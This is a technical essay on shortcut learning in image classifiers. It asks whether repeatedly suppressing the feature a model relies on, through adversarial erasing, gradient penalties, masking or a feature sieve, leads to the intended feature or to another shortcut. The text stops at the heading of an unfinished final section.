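# Does repeatedly removing the feature a model relies on lead it to the intended feature or to the next shortcut?

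## Shortcuts and the loop that suppresses them

Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to rely on cues that correlate with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

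One family of remedies repeatedly identifies the cue a model relies on most, removes it, retrains the model, and checks which cue it relies on next. This loop may end with a model that uses the intended feature, or with one that has replaced one bad cue with another.

Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers who use one name mostly cite others who use it, so the same idea often appears under different names.

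### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, now a standard test, is a dataset for classifying photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (an ocean or a lake) or land backgrounds (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

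A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number, and calls it useful if that number times the label averages to more than zero. Suppose waterbirds are labeled +1 and landbirds −1, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. The product is +1 when bird and background match and −1 when they don't. They match in 95% of the training set, so the average there is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. (The paper also rescales each feature, which changes the number slightly.) The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the average there is zero.

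That drop makes the background a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once conditions change. The bird is the intended feature, the one the designers want the model to use; some papers call it the core feature. The images alone don't determine which feature is the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that uses the same example, points out that the bird would be the spurious cue for someone who wanted to classify by habitat. A shortcut also doesn't need a natural connection to the label. If only the waterbird photographs happened to carry a photographer's signature, the signature would be a shortcut too.

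A model may use the background even when there is a bird in every picture, because training only adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Any feature that helps predict the labels lowers the loss, whether or not the designers intended the model to use it. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned location instead, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Which useful feature a network learns first depends partly on simplicity bias, a preference for simple features.

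A model may not use a feature even when it is useful, so the loop requires a measure of reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when someone alters the feature and holds everything else fixed. For the birds, that means pasting the same bird onto a different background and comparing the two outputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a version of reliance as the model's loss with the feature scrambled divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. It also emphasizes that two models can predict about equally well while relying on quite different variables. Reliance is therefore a property of one trained model, and retraining can change it even when accuracy stays the same.

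Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring which feature a model relies on. In an example from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a model correctly identifies a water ouzel because of the water around it. In another image, the model mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah even though its attention is on the animal.

### The loop

Stripped down, the procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model on the labelled data.
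2. Find the feature the model relies on most.
3. Suppress that feature.
4. Retrain, then go back to step 2.

Suppression here covers any step that stops a model from using a feature, and it can act in four places.

- **Input:** one can erase the image region that matters most, which is what adversarial erasing does round after round, as Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, describe.
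- **Gradients:** one can add a penalty to the loss that grows with the output's sensitivity to the pixels inside a mask around the shortcut.
- **Internal activations:** one can estimate the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the shortcut, and shift every input along it to a neutral value.
- **Training data:** one can replace the shortcut so that it no longer goes with the label, for instance by swapping backgrounds, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates with a detector trained on 287 extra images.

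Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, ran several rounds of such a loop on a network that classifies skin lesions. They had found that it used marks doctors draw on the skin, band-aids, and rulers, none of which have anything to do with the disease. They suppressed these one at a time with a gradient penalty, keeping the earlier penalties so the network would not relearn an old shortcut. After each round, they measured what share of the network's "relevance", a heatmap score for how much each pixel contributed to its prediction, fell on each of the three.

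| Suppressed so far | Skin marker (%) | Band-aid (%) | Ruler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| All three | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 |

Each round reduced the relevance of its target, and the first two also reduced the relevance of the other objects, perhaps because the network's internal features for them overlap. The skin marker's relevance went back up in the last round, but by an amount small enough to be noise. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 80.1% to 79.9%. The table doesn't show what the model relied on instead, because it covers only known shortcuts. The relevance that the band-aids lost may have shifted to the lesion or to a fourth object that nobody was tracking.

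A newer version of the loop, from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), takes shortcuts in order of size, whereas Pahde and colleagues didn't start with the largest. It ranks a list of candidate edits, such as a new background, by how far each moves the model's logit, the raw score behind its prediction. After checking a sample of the edited images, the procedure retrains the model on edited data. It stops when no remaining candidate moves the logit more than edits known to be irrelevant, such as a mirror flip. This rule is better than stopping when the results look good, but it too covers only the candidates on the list.

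### Class activation maps

Step 2 often depends on a heatmap. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such heatmap, the class activation map, which shows how strongly each part of an image supports a given class.

The last convolutional layer of an image network consists of units that each respond to some visual pattern. Each unit produces a coarse grid of activations, high where its pattern occurs. Write f₁(x, y) for the activation of unit 1 at grid position (x, y), f₂(x, y) for unit 2, and so on. The network sums each unit's grid into one number, multiplies that number by a learned weight for the class in question (w₁, w₂ and so on), and adds up the results to get the class score. Since all of this is multiplication and addition, the order can change: apply the weights at each position first, and sum over positions afterwards.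 The map is what stands at each position before that last sum:

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + wₙfₙ(x, y)

The values of M over the grid add up to the class score, so each value is one position's contribution to that score. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

Suppose unit 1 responds to bills and unit 2 to ripples, and their weights for "waterbird" are 0.5 and 2. Over the bill the activations are 4 and 0, so M = 2. Over open water they are 0 and 3, so M = 6, and the heatmap is brightest where there is no bird. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), the activation maps of an ordinarily trained model on Waterbirds also often highlight the background. Even a map that highlights the animal tends to cover only part of it. Zhou and colleagues' maps, for example, highlight the head of a hen or a dog.

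A map of this kind shows which regions contribute to a score. It doesn't show what would happen if a region changed, so it is weaker evidence of reliance than swapping backgrounds.

### Two scores

To measure how well a model outlines an object, researchers compare the predicted region with a hand-drawn one. Intersection-over-union divides the number of pixels the two regions share by the number in either, and mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) averages this over the classes. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) calls mIoU the standard metric for the task.

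Suppose a bird fills 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image, and the predicted region has 25 pixels, 15 of them on the bird. The two regions share 15 pixels and together cover 30, so the bird scores 0.5. The same calculation for the background gives 70/85, or 0.82, and the mIoU is the average of the two, 0.66. Predicting no bird anywhere would get 80% of the pixels right but score zero on the bird, for an mIoU of 0.4. Predicting too small or too large a region also lowers the score. A region that covers only 5 pixels of the head scores 5/20 = 0.25 on the bird, and a 60-pixel region that includes the whole bird scores 20/60 = 0.33.

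The usual score for classification is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of test images with the same label and shortcut. Waterbirds has four groups because it combines two kinds of bird with two backgrounds. Out of 100 images, a model might correctly classify all 70 landbirds on land, all 20 waterbirds on water, 4 of 5 landbirds on water, and 2 of 5 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy would be 96%, but its worst-group accuracy would be 40%. Sagawa and colleagues found a real gap of this kind with standard training, which gave 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

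Results have since improved considerably. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports the first worst-group accuracy above 90% for training data in which bird and background always match. Baselines have also changed. Standard training gets 74.1% in Alavi's experiments on Waterbirds, so a method's gain is hard to interpret without its baseline.

### What the outcomes would look like

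Suppose someone suppresses the background and retrains the model. If the model now relies on the bird, its output changes when the bird is replaced but stays almost the same when only the background is. Accuracy on waterbirds in forests rises towards that of the other groups, and worst-group accuracy rises with it. In a segmentation task, the heatmap covers more of the bird's body and mIoU increases.

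If the model has switched to another shortcut, it does just as well on the background test as if it had learned the intended feature. The switch shows up only when someone alters the other shortcut and the output changes more than it used to, or when someone tests the model on images where that shortcut points to the wrong label. In segmentation, the heatmap extends beyond the bird and mIoU falls.

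Accuracy measures can move in opposite directions when a shortcut is removed. Alavi added a second shortcut to Waterbirds, a watermark that matches the label 90% of the time. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising the watermark as well raised it to 98.2%. But randomising the background alone also lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading, from 97.3% to 93.5%. The model may have come to rely more on the watermark, or it may have lost the matching background that used to offset a misleading watermark. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring reliance on the watermark directly. Worst-group accuracy can also miss reliance on a shortcut that nobody has listed, because the groups are defined only by listed shortcuts.

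Sometimes a correction leads the model to neither the intended feature nor another shortcut. When Pahde and colleagues stamped a piece of text onto training images of one class, one of their networks came to rely on it so heavily that accuracy fell to 19.1% when every test image had the text. Two of the four correction methods changed that figure by less than a percentage point. Those two methods retrained only the final layers, which was apparently too little for the network to learn another way of doing the task.

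There are three views about where the loop leads. The first is that enough rounds of suppression will uncover the intended feature. The second is that suppression makes the model switch to another predictive feature, which is likely to be another shortcut. The third is that the outcome depends on information from outside the training labels, such as masks, edits or a person's judgement of which features should count.

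## Erasing image regions to uncover the whole object

The original case for the view that repeated suppression uncovers the intended feature comes from image segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. Training a network to do this normally requires masks, in which a person has outlined every object by hand. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, estimate that this takes several minutes per image. Giving the whole image a label such as "dog" is much faster, so researchers have looked for ways to get masks from labels alone.

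Class activation maps can be used to train a segmentation network from image-level labels. One can train an ordinary classifier on the labels, compute its map for "dog", treat the bright region as a rough mask, and train the segmentation network on many such masks. However, the map often highlights only the head, which can be enough to identify a dog. That is fine for a classifier, but a segmentation network trained on these masks learns to label only the head as dog. Chen and Sun (2023), in *Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Image-Level Labels*, survey the field and find that most research aims to make these maps more complete.

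In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) proposed covering the head and training the classifier again. The body also helps to identify a dog, so a classifier that can no longer use the head should learn to use the body. Its new map would then highlight the body, and combining the two regions would make a better mask.

### The algorithm

Wei and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark of photographs with 20 object classes, including dogs, cars, boats and chairs. They trained on 10,582 images, using only the image labels.

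1. Train a classifier on the images and their labels.
2. For each training image, compute a class activation map for every class in its label. A photograph of a dog on a sofa gets two maps.
3. Mark the pixels where a map's value exceeds a threshold.
4. Add the marked pixels to a stored region for that image and class.
5. Replace the marked pixels with the mean pixel value of all the training images.
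6. Train a classifier on the altered images and return to step 2.
7. Stop when training no longer converges well.
8. Output the stored regions, which are the union of everything erased.

The threshold in step 3 determines how much each round removes. Wei and colleagues describe the erased pixels as the "top 20% of the largest value", which is ambiguous. They credit the fraction to two earlier papers, by Zhou and colleagues and by Kolesnikov and Lampert, which both keep every location whose value is above 20% of the map's maximum. Wei and colleagues probably used the same threshold for erasing, so if the maximum is 10, they would erase every pixel with a value above 2. This removes far more per round than erasing only values above 8.

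Step 7 is based on the idea that a classifier with nothing useful left to learn from will end training with a high loss, but the algorithm gives no numerical threshold for "high".

The stored regions show where the objects are, but a segmentation network also needs examples of background. These come from a saliency detector, a separate program that estimates which parts of an image stand out. Pixels with low saliency count as background. Wei and colleagues set a lower cutoff for indoor classes such as sofas and tables, because the detector might otherwise assign some of these objects to the background. The segmentation network ignores pixels during training where an erased region overlaps the low-saliency background, which gives some protection against erasing too much. If a late round erases a patch of plain lawn next to the dog, and the detector gives the lawn low saliency, the network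 doesn't learn to label those pixels "dog".

A made-up example shows how the union of the erased regions should behave. Suppose a dog fills 40 cells of a grid. The first round erases 10 cells of head, the second 15 cells of back and chest, and the third 10 cells of legs. The fourth erases the last 5 cells of dog and 15 cells of lawn. The intersection-over-union with the dog's true outline rises from 10/40 = 0.25 to 25/40 = 0.63 and then 35/40 = 0.88. After the fourth round it drops to 40/55 = 0.73, even though the erased regions now cover the entire dog.

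### Four rounds on PASCAL VOC

The real results follow the same pattern. Wei and colleagues ran four rounds of erasing. They trained one segmentation network on the regions from the first round, another on those from the first two, and so on. They scored each network on the 1,449 validation images, which have masks. The table gives the classifier's loss at the end of each round, the mIoU over all 21 classes (20 objects and background), and the scores for four individual classes.

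| Rounds merged | Classifier loss in last round | mIoU (%) | Background | Dog | Car | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.05 | 44.9 | 82.6 | 52.4 | 29.2 | 61.4 |
| 2 | about 0.08 | 49.5 | 82.2 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 69.7 |
| 3 | about 0.10 | 50.9 | 78.5 | 61.6 | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | about 0.15 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 55.9 |

The second round improved results for 16 of the 20 object classes. In some images it also found objects that the first round had missed. In a photograph of three cows, the first classifier's map covered only the cow on the right, and the other two appeared only after that cow was erased.

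In the third round, ten classes improved and ten got worse. The average rose by 1.4 points, with about four fifths of the net gain coming from motorbikes, which gained 13.5 points, and cars, which gained 10.3. The background score fell by 3.7 points in the same round, so the regions had probably begun to spill over the edges of objects before the average reached its peak. In the fourth round, 15 classes got worse.

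The best number of rounds therefore varied by class. Cars, tables and motorbikes were still improving in round four, while sheep, cats and horses did best with two rounds, and buses, chairs and people with one. Using the best number for each class would raise the average over the 20 objects from 49.5 to about 51.1, but this figure is optimistic because it depends on choosing the number of rounds after seeing the scores.

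Wei and colleagues attribute the drop in round four to over-erasing. With most of the object gone, the classifier has to recognise the class from its surroundings, so the map highlights background, which goes into the mask as if it were object. The rising loss fits this account, because it means that each round leaves less information about the label. But the loss could also rise to 0.15 if the remaining pixels still showed a small part of the object, such as a hoof. The direct evidence for over-erasing is a handful of example images in which the fourth round's regions lie off the object.

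Object size may explain some of the differences between classes. Every image gets the same number of rounds of erasing, so a small sheep could be completely erased after two, while a car that fills the frame still has doors and wheels left.

Erasing alone scored 50.9% on the validation images, a decent result for its time. Kolesnikov and Lampert scored about the same, 50.7%, using a single round of maps and extra loss terms that encouraged objects of plausible size with boundaries that follow the image. Wei and colleagues reached 55.0% by adding a second component, which uses the classifier's confidence in each class to clean up the masks during training. Kolesnikov and Lampert list 67.6% for a similar network trained on hand-drawn masks. Later methods far exceed all of these scores, and *CRF Loss is How Networks Should Learn Boundaries in Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2026) reports 81.1%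 from image labels.

The rest of the object can also be found without erasing. A year later, in *Revisiting Dilated Convolution*, a paper with the same first author, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2018) objected that erasing requires training several classifiers in turn. They instead used one classifier and added filters that sample pixels further apart, so that a position on the dog's body also responds to the head nearby. The score rose to 60.4%. Wide spacing had the familiar side effect of making the maps highlight areas outside the object, so they kept the spacing small and averaged several maps to reduce this.

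### Why the first regions lay on the object

The early rounds helped because the classifier relied on part of the object before the first erasure. The algorithm doesn't ensure this, since it erases whatever the map highlights and labels the result "dog".

Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, used the same dataset and the same kind of map to check how often a classifier's regions belong to the object. For each class, they collected the regions that the maps assigned to it, grouped them by the network's internal activations, and had a person mark each group as object or "distractor". Of the 20 classes, only boats and trains had significant distractors (water and tracks). On ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, 182 had at least one. Discarding the distractors and retraining raised the validation score by 12.9 points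 for boats and 10.0 for trains.

PASCAL VOC was therefore a favourable dataset for erasing, since 18 of its 20 classes started from roughly the right spot. If a bad start were decisive, boats and trains should have done poorly in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Boats did do poorly, as their score rose from 38.3% to 40.8% but fell back to 38.5% after four rounds. Trains, however, climbed from 35.1% to 49.5% in three rounds. Perhaps later rounds found enough of the train to outweigh the tracks, or Wei and colleagues' classifier relied less on tracks than the one Kolesnikov and Lampert inspected.

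Which feature comes first also depends on the model. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on an earlier edition of the same benchmark. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that applies a linear rule to summary statistics of small image patches. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. The network's average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above those without it, was 81.6%, and the older method's was 80.5%. A relevance heatmap showed that the network used the horse, while the older method relied mostly on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. When the researchers removed the tag from an image, the older method's heatmap changed completely, while the network's hardly changed. The older method also relied on the water to recognise boats.

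With the same images and labels, an erasing loop that started from the Fisher vector classifier would therefore have stored a copyright tag as the first part of the horse.

Besides a good start, the method needs the parts of the object to predict the label better than the surroundings do, because the loop removes features roughly in order of how much the classifier relies on them. For example, it has to erase a dog's body before the sofa. This mostly held in the first two rounds, but surroundings also carry a good deal of information about the label. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) describes networks trained only on backgrounds that recognised the class of the missing object better than people did, although people did better than networks when only the object was visible. A classifier can therefore still learn from the background once the object is erased, which may be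 why the loss rose only to 0.15 in round four.

How much the surroundings help to identify an object varies by class. Bach and colleagues found that their Fisher vector classifier made little use of context for cars, motorbikes and bicycles, and suggested that a street can't help to tell these three apart. The scores for cars and motorbikes also kept improving through all four rounds of erasing. If the street doesn't help to distinguish a car from a motorbike, the classifier will probably keep relying on the car while any of it remains. But the score for bicycles hardly moved from 27.5%, so this is at best part of the explanation.

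### Keeping the regions or keeping the model

Adversarial erasing runs almost the same loop as shortcut removal, but it keeps the union of the regions it erased and discards the classifiers. Shortcut removal instead keeps the last model and discards the features it suppressed. In Alavi's loop, for example, people would use the model from the final retraining.

This reverses the meaning of each removal. When Wei and colleagues erase a dog's head, they record it as something they want, whereas a shortcut-removal method randomises the background of a bird photograph because its designers don't want the model to rely on it. The same run can then succeed for one purpose and fail for the other, as two simplified cases show.

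| Order in which the classifier relies on features | Union of erased regions | Model left after the last removal |
|---|---|---|
| Head, then body, then lawn (stopping once head and body are erased) | The whole dog | Relies on the lawn |
| Copyright tag, then horse (stopping once the tag is erased) | The tag, and no horse | Relies on the horse |

In the first case the mask is excellent, but the classifier trained on the erased images recognises dogs by their surroundings and would fail on a dog indoors. Wei and colleagues' fourth classifier was in roughly this position. Based on their account of round four, it would be the worst of the four to use as a classifier. In the second case the mask is useless, but the model is what the designers wanted.

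The success of adversarial erasing therefore supports only part of the first view. It is good evidence that a classifier will learn another cue from the same labels when its strongest cue is removed, and that the new cue can be one the designers care about. But the classifier turned to the dog's body because it had started from the head, which is part of the same object. A shortcut is not part of the object, so the dog example gives no reason to expect that removing a shortcut will lead to a better feature.

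Running one round too many also does less harm when the regions from all rounds are combined than when only the last model is kept. The union still contains the good regions from earlier rounds, so over-erasing lowered mIoU by only 2.1 points in Wei and colleagues' experiments. If the final round removes the intended feature, the last model has to rely on whatever is left, even if earlier models used the right feature.

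### The choice of three rounds

Wei and colleagues merged the regions from the first three rounds and left out the fourth, they say, to keep background out of the masks. They cite the training losses, example images, and validation scores as evidence, but don't say which of these they based the decision on.

Of the three kinds of evidence, only the losses come from image labels alone. To use them, someone would have to decide that a loss of 0.10 is acceptable and 0.15 isn't, and nothing in the losses marks the edge of an object. Judging the example images takes a person who can see where the dog ends. The validation scores depend on masks, and Kolesnikov and Lampert explain in *Seed, Expand and Constrain* that researchers have the masks for the validation images and can compute these scores themselves, while the masks for the test images stay on the benchmark's server. If the choice was based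 on these scores, then hand-drawn outlines of 1,449 images helped determine how long to run a method that trains only on labels.

The result is still credible. Three rounds also scored 52.8% on the test images, whose masks the researchers never saw, slightly above the 52.7% of the best earlier method that used only image labels. Choosing among four options added at most two bits of outside information. A wrong choice would also have made little difference, since stopping after two rounds would have lost 1.4 points.

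Still, those two bits concern exactly what the labels leave out. Kolesnikov and Lampert had argued that image labels don't contain the information needed to separate an object from things that always appear with it, and later researchers proved this. Kolesnikov and Lampert's remedy was to ask a person, which took a few minutes for all 20 classes. Choosing a single stopping point for the whole dataset is a cruder form of the same help, and by the validation scores that point was wrong for at least 13 of the 20 classes. Wei and colleagues suggest varying the number of rounds by image as future work, which would require deciding where the object ends in each of the 10,582 training images.

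## Methods that suppress a favoured feature so that the model learns another

Shortcut removal, unlike adversarial erasing, starts from a bad cue, so it succeeds only if the last model uses the intended feature. The best evidence that this can happen comes from four methods published between 2017 and 2023. They suppress the favoured feature in different places (the loss, the image, the network's early layers and its input directions), and the model has to learn a replacement by itself.

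### Penalising input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, suppress a feature by changing the loss. They use input gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes with one input value, such as a pixel's brightness. If someone marks the pixels that shouldn't matter, training with the new loss can push the gradients at those pixels towards zero.

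Let A(n, d) be 1 if input value d of image n is marked and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = −Σₙ log pₙ(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A(n, d) × g(n, d)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₙ is the model's probability for a class, and g(n, d) is the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over all classes, with respect to input value d. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, the second penalises gradients at marked inputs, and the third keeps the model's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues mostly set λ₁ to 1,000, so a gradient of 0.01 at a marked pixel adds 0.1 to the loss and a gradient of 0.1 adds 10. They penalise gradients at irrelevant inputs, rather than rewarding them at relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

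The marks can come from a person. When nobody knows what to mark, a procedure called "find another explanation" takes them from earlier models:

1. Train a model with no marks.
2. In each training image, mark the inputs whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 67%, of the largest.
3. Train another model with the penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the new model's strongest inputs to the marks and return to step 3.
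5. Stop when accuracy falls or the gradients stop moving to new places.

The result is a series of models, and an expert inspects them and picks one.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true, so either rule alone classifies every image. With ordinary training, the model learned the corner rule every time. It may be easier to learn because the corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top pixels can differ in 24.

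The first model's strongest gradients were at the corners, so the procedure marked the corners. The second model used the top row instead and was still accurate. The third model, trained with both places marked, did no better than guessing, and its gradients were noise. Ross and colleagues had to raise the penalty strength λ₁ to a million for this last step. They warn that accuracy may be misleading with such a large penalty, and they put more weight on the absence of a new explanation.

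The experiment shows that suppression can make a model learn a rule that ordinary training never finds. But the drop in accuracy shows only that no rules are left to learn, not which one is intended. The second model would be right if the corners were the shortcut, and the first if the top row were, but the images and labels would be the same in both cases.

A harder test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in training but is random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same network scored 96% on test digits without squares. One round of "find another explanation" raised test accuracy to roughly that baseline, although nobody had marked the squares.

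By the last round, however, some models had started using the squares again, possibly because the penalty discourages features without removing them. Once the strokes of the digit are penalised too, using the squares no longer carries a larger penalty than using the strokes.

The gradient is also a fragile measure of reliance, because it describes only tiny changes to the input. A model's output can barely respond to a tiny change in a pixel's brightness yet change sharply with a slightly larger one. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient within a set distance of the image, varying only the masked pixels. Computing that maximum exactly is intractable, so the paper approximates it in several ways.

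On Ghitu and colleagues' version of Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the 2017 penalty and 94.7% with the best variant of their new penalty. On photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 51.7%, 63.0% and 78.2%. The older penalty also lowered average accuracy on the lesions from 82.0% to 72.5%, and they found that it had made the model insensitive to the relevant pixels as well as the masked ones. Their improvement applies to the version with masks, in which a person or program has already marked the irrelevant pixels.

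### Masking the regions a model uses

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) is closer to adversarial erasing. It trains a network normally, then computes a heatmap for each training image using a gradient-based relative of the class activation map. It blacks out every location whose heatmap value is more than two standard deviations above that image's average. It then trains the same network on the masked images for one pass through the data, with a low learning rate and the ordinary classification loss.

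This second stage is short because longer training, or a higher learning rate, made the network forget what it had learned. The final model is therefore supposed to combine old and new cues. That is useful if the old cue was a cow's head and the new one is its skin, but if the old cue was the grass, the model may still rely on it to some extent.

MaskTune's main test without group labels used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%.

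On Waterbirds, masking raised worst-group accuracy by less, from 80.8% to 86.4%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had first corrected the dataset by removing images with extra birds and fixing mislabelled species. Standard training on the corrected data reached 80.8%, about 20 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Cleaning the data may therefore have helped more than masking did, though the training setups could also differ.

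The method can also keep both models and abstain when they disagree. It multiplies the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to a class, and answers only if the product exceeds a threshold. Suppose the original model uses the grass and the new one uses the cow. For a cow on grass, both might give "cow" a probability of 0.9, so the product is 0.81. For a cow on a beach, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.9, so the product is 0.18 and the system would abstain. For linear models that fit the training data, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that the two models agree on a new example exactly when the masked feature relates to the others as it did in training.

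If the system abstains when the two models disagree and sends the image to a person, it doesn't have to decide which model is right. On photographs of cats and dogs, the error rate fell from 4.8% to 1.9% when the system declined to answer about a tenth of the time. The threshold for abstaining was set on validation images to give the desired share of answers, which requires no information about shortcuts. But this dataset had no planted shortcut, so the result doesn't show that the two models disagree when a shortcut fails.

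The experiment most relevant to repeated feature removal is in the paper's appendix. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added two coloured patches to images of handwritten digits, each a separate shortcut, and ran up to three rounds of masking. The table gives accuracy on test images where the patches are misleading.

| Rounds of masking | Earlier masks kept (%) | Earlier masks removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
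| 1 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 30.7 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 24.9 |

After one round of masking, the network's accuracy was still worse than guessing, which suggests that it had switched from one patch to the other. After two rounds, it used the digit. When each round's mask replaced the previous one, accuracy never recovered, probably because covering the second patch exposed the first again.

This is good evidence for the loop, but the method appeared to fail after one round and produced the intended feature only after the second. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used a single round in their main experiments to save time. They suggest stopping the loop when the network can no longer fit the masked training images, a rule much like the one in adversarial erasing. This stops the loop only when no useful features are left, by which point the intended feature has been removed too.

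### The feature sieve

Heatmaps can't isolate a shortcut that has no location, such as the colour of the whole image. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) instead suppress features inside the network. They assume that simple features appear in the early layers and then crowd out more complex ones, so they attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's activations. This training doesn't change the main network, so the auxiliary network can only use features already present in that layer.

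After a set number of batches, the method freezes the auxiliary network and updates the main network's layers below it with a "forgetting loss". For K classes, with q₁ to q_K as the auxiliary network's probabilities, the loss is

L_forget = −(1/K)(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_K)

The loss is smallest when the auxiliary network gives every class the same probability. With two classes, it is 2.31 if the network gives one class a probability of 99%, and 0.69 if it gives each class 50%. To minimise the loss, the early layers therefore have to change until the auxiliary network can't distinguish the classes. Ordinary training then resumes, the auxiliary network learns to use whatever is now predictive, and the cycle repeats.

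Tiwari and Shenoy point out that the simple feature is sometimes the best one, so they don't erase it by default. They tune the auxiliary network's position and size, the forgetting loss's weight and the interval between erasures using validation accuracy as an estimate of how well the model generalises. This tuning can result in almost no forgetting. The chosen weight on the forgetting loss ranged from 3 to 75 across their real-world experiments.

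Tiwari and Shenoy's experiment with coloured digits shows the role of the validation data. In training, every 0 was red and every 1 was green, so colour and shape predicted the label equally well. They tuned the sieve with each of two validation sets, one with random colours and the other with random digits.

| Feature the validation data favoured | Accuracy with random colours (%) | Accuracy with random digits (%) |
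|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.5 | 58.1 |
| Colour | 52.4 | 99.6 |

With the same training data, the sieve produced a model that used shape or one that used colour, depending on the validation set, whereas ordinary training favoured colour both times. Tiwari and Shenoy present the sieve's dependence on the validation set as controllability, which is useful if a small amount of vetted data exists. But it also means that the validation set, rather than suppression itself, determined which feature the model used.

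Suppressing a feature also didn't guarantee that the network learned the other one. In a second dataset, each image paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the validation data favoured the vehicles, the sieve removed nearly all use of the digit, and accuracy fell to 48.9%, about chance, when the vehicles were random. Yet accuracy when the digits were random was only 62.4%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

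The results on real photographs are stronger. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset, the training images show six human activities in typical settings, such as climbing on rocks, and the test images show them in unusual ones, such as climbing on ice. With a fifth of the test images used for validation, the sieve reached 72.1% accuracy, against 51.9% for ordinary training. With only training-set images used for validation, it reached 65.8%, against 35.3%.

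That last comparison is among the best evidence that suppression uncovers the intended feature, because the link between activity and setting held in every validation image. But some of the 30-point gain may come from better starting features. The sieve began with a network pretrained on ImageNet, and a comparison method that combined self-supervised learning with ordinary training scored 60.9% without erasing anything.

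### Training on unused directions

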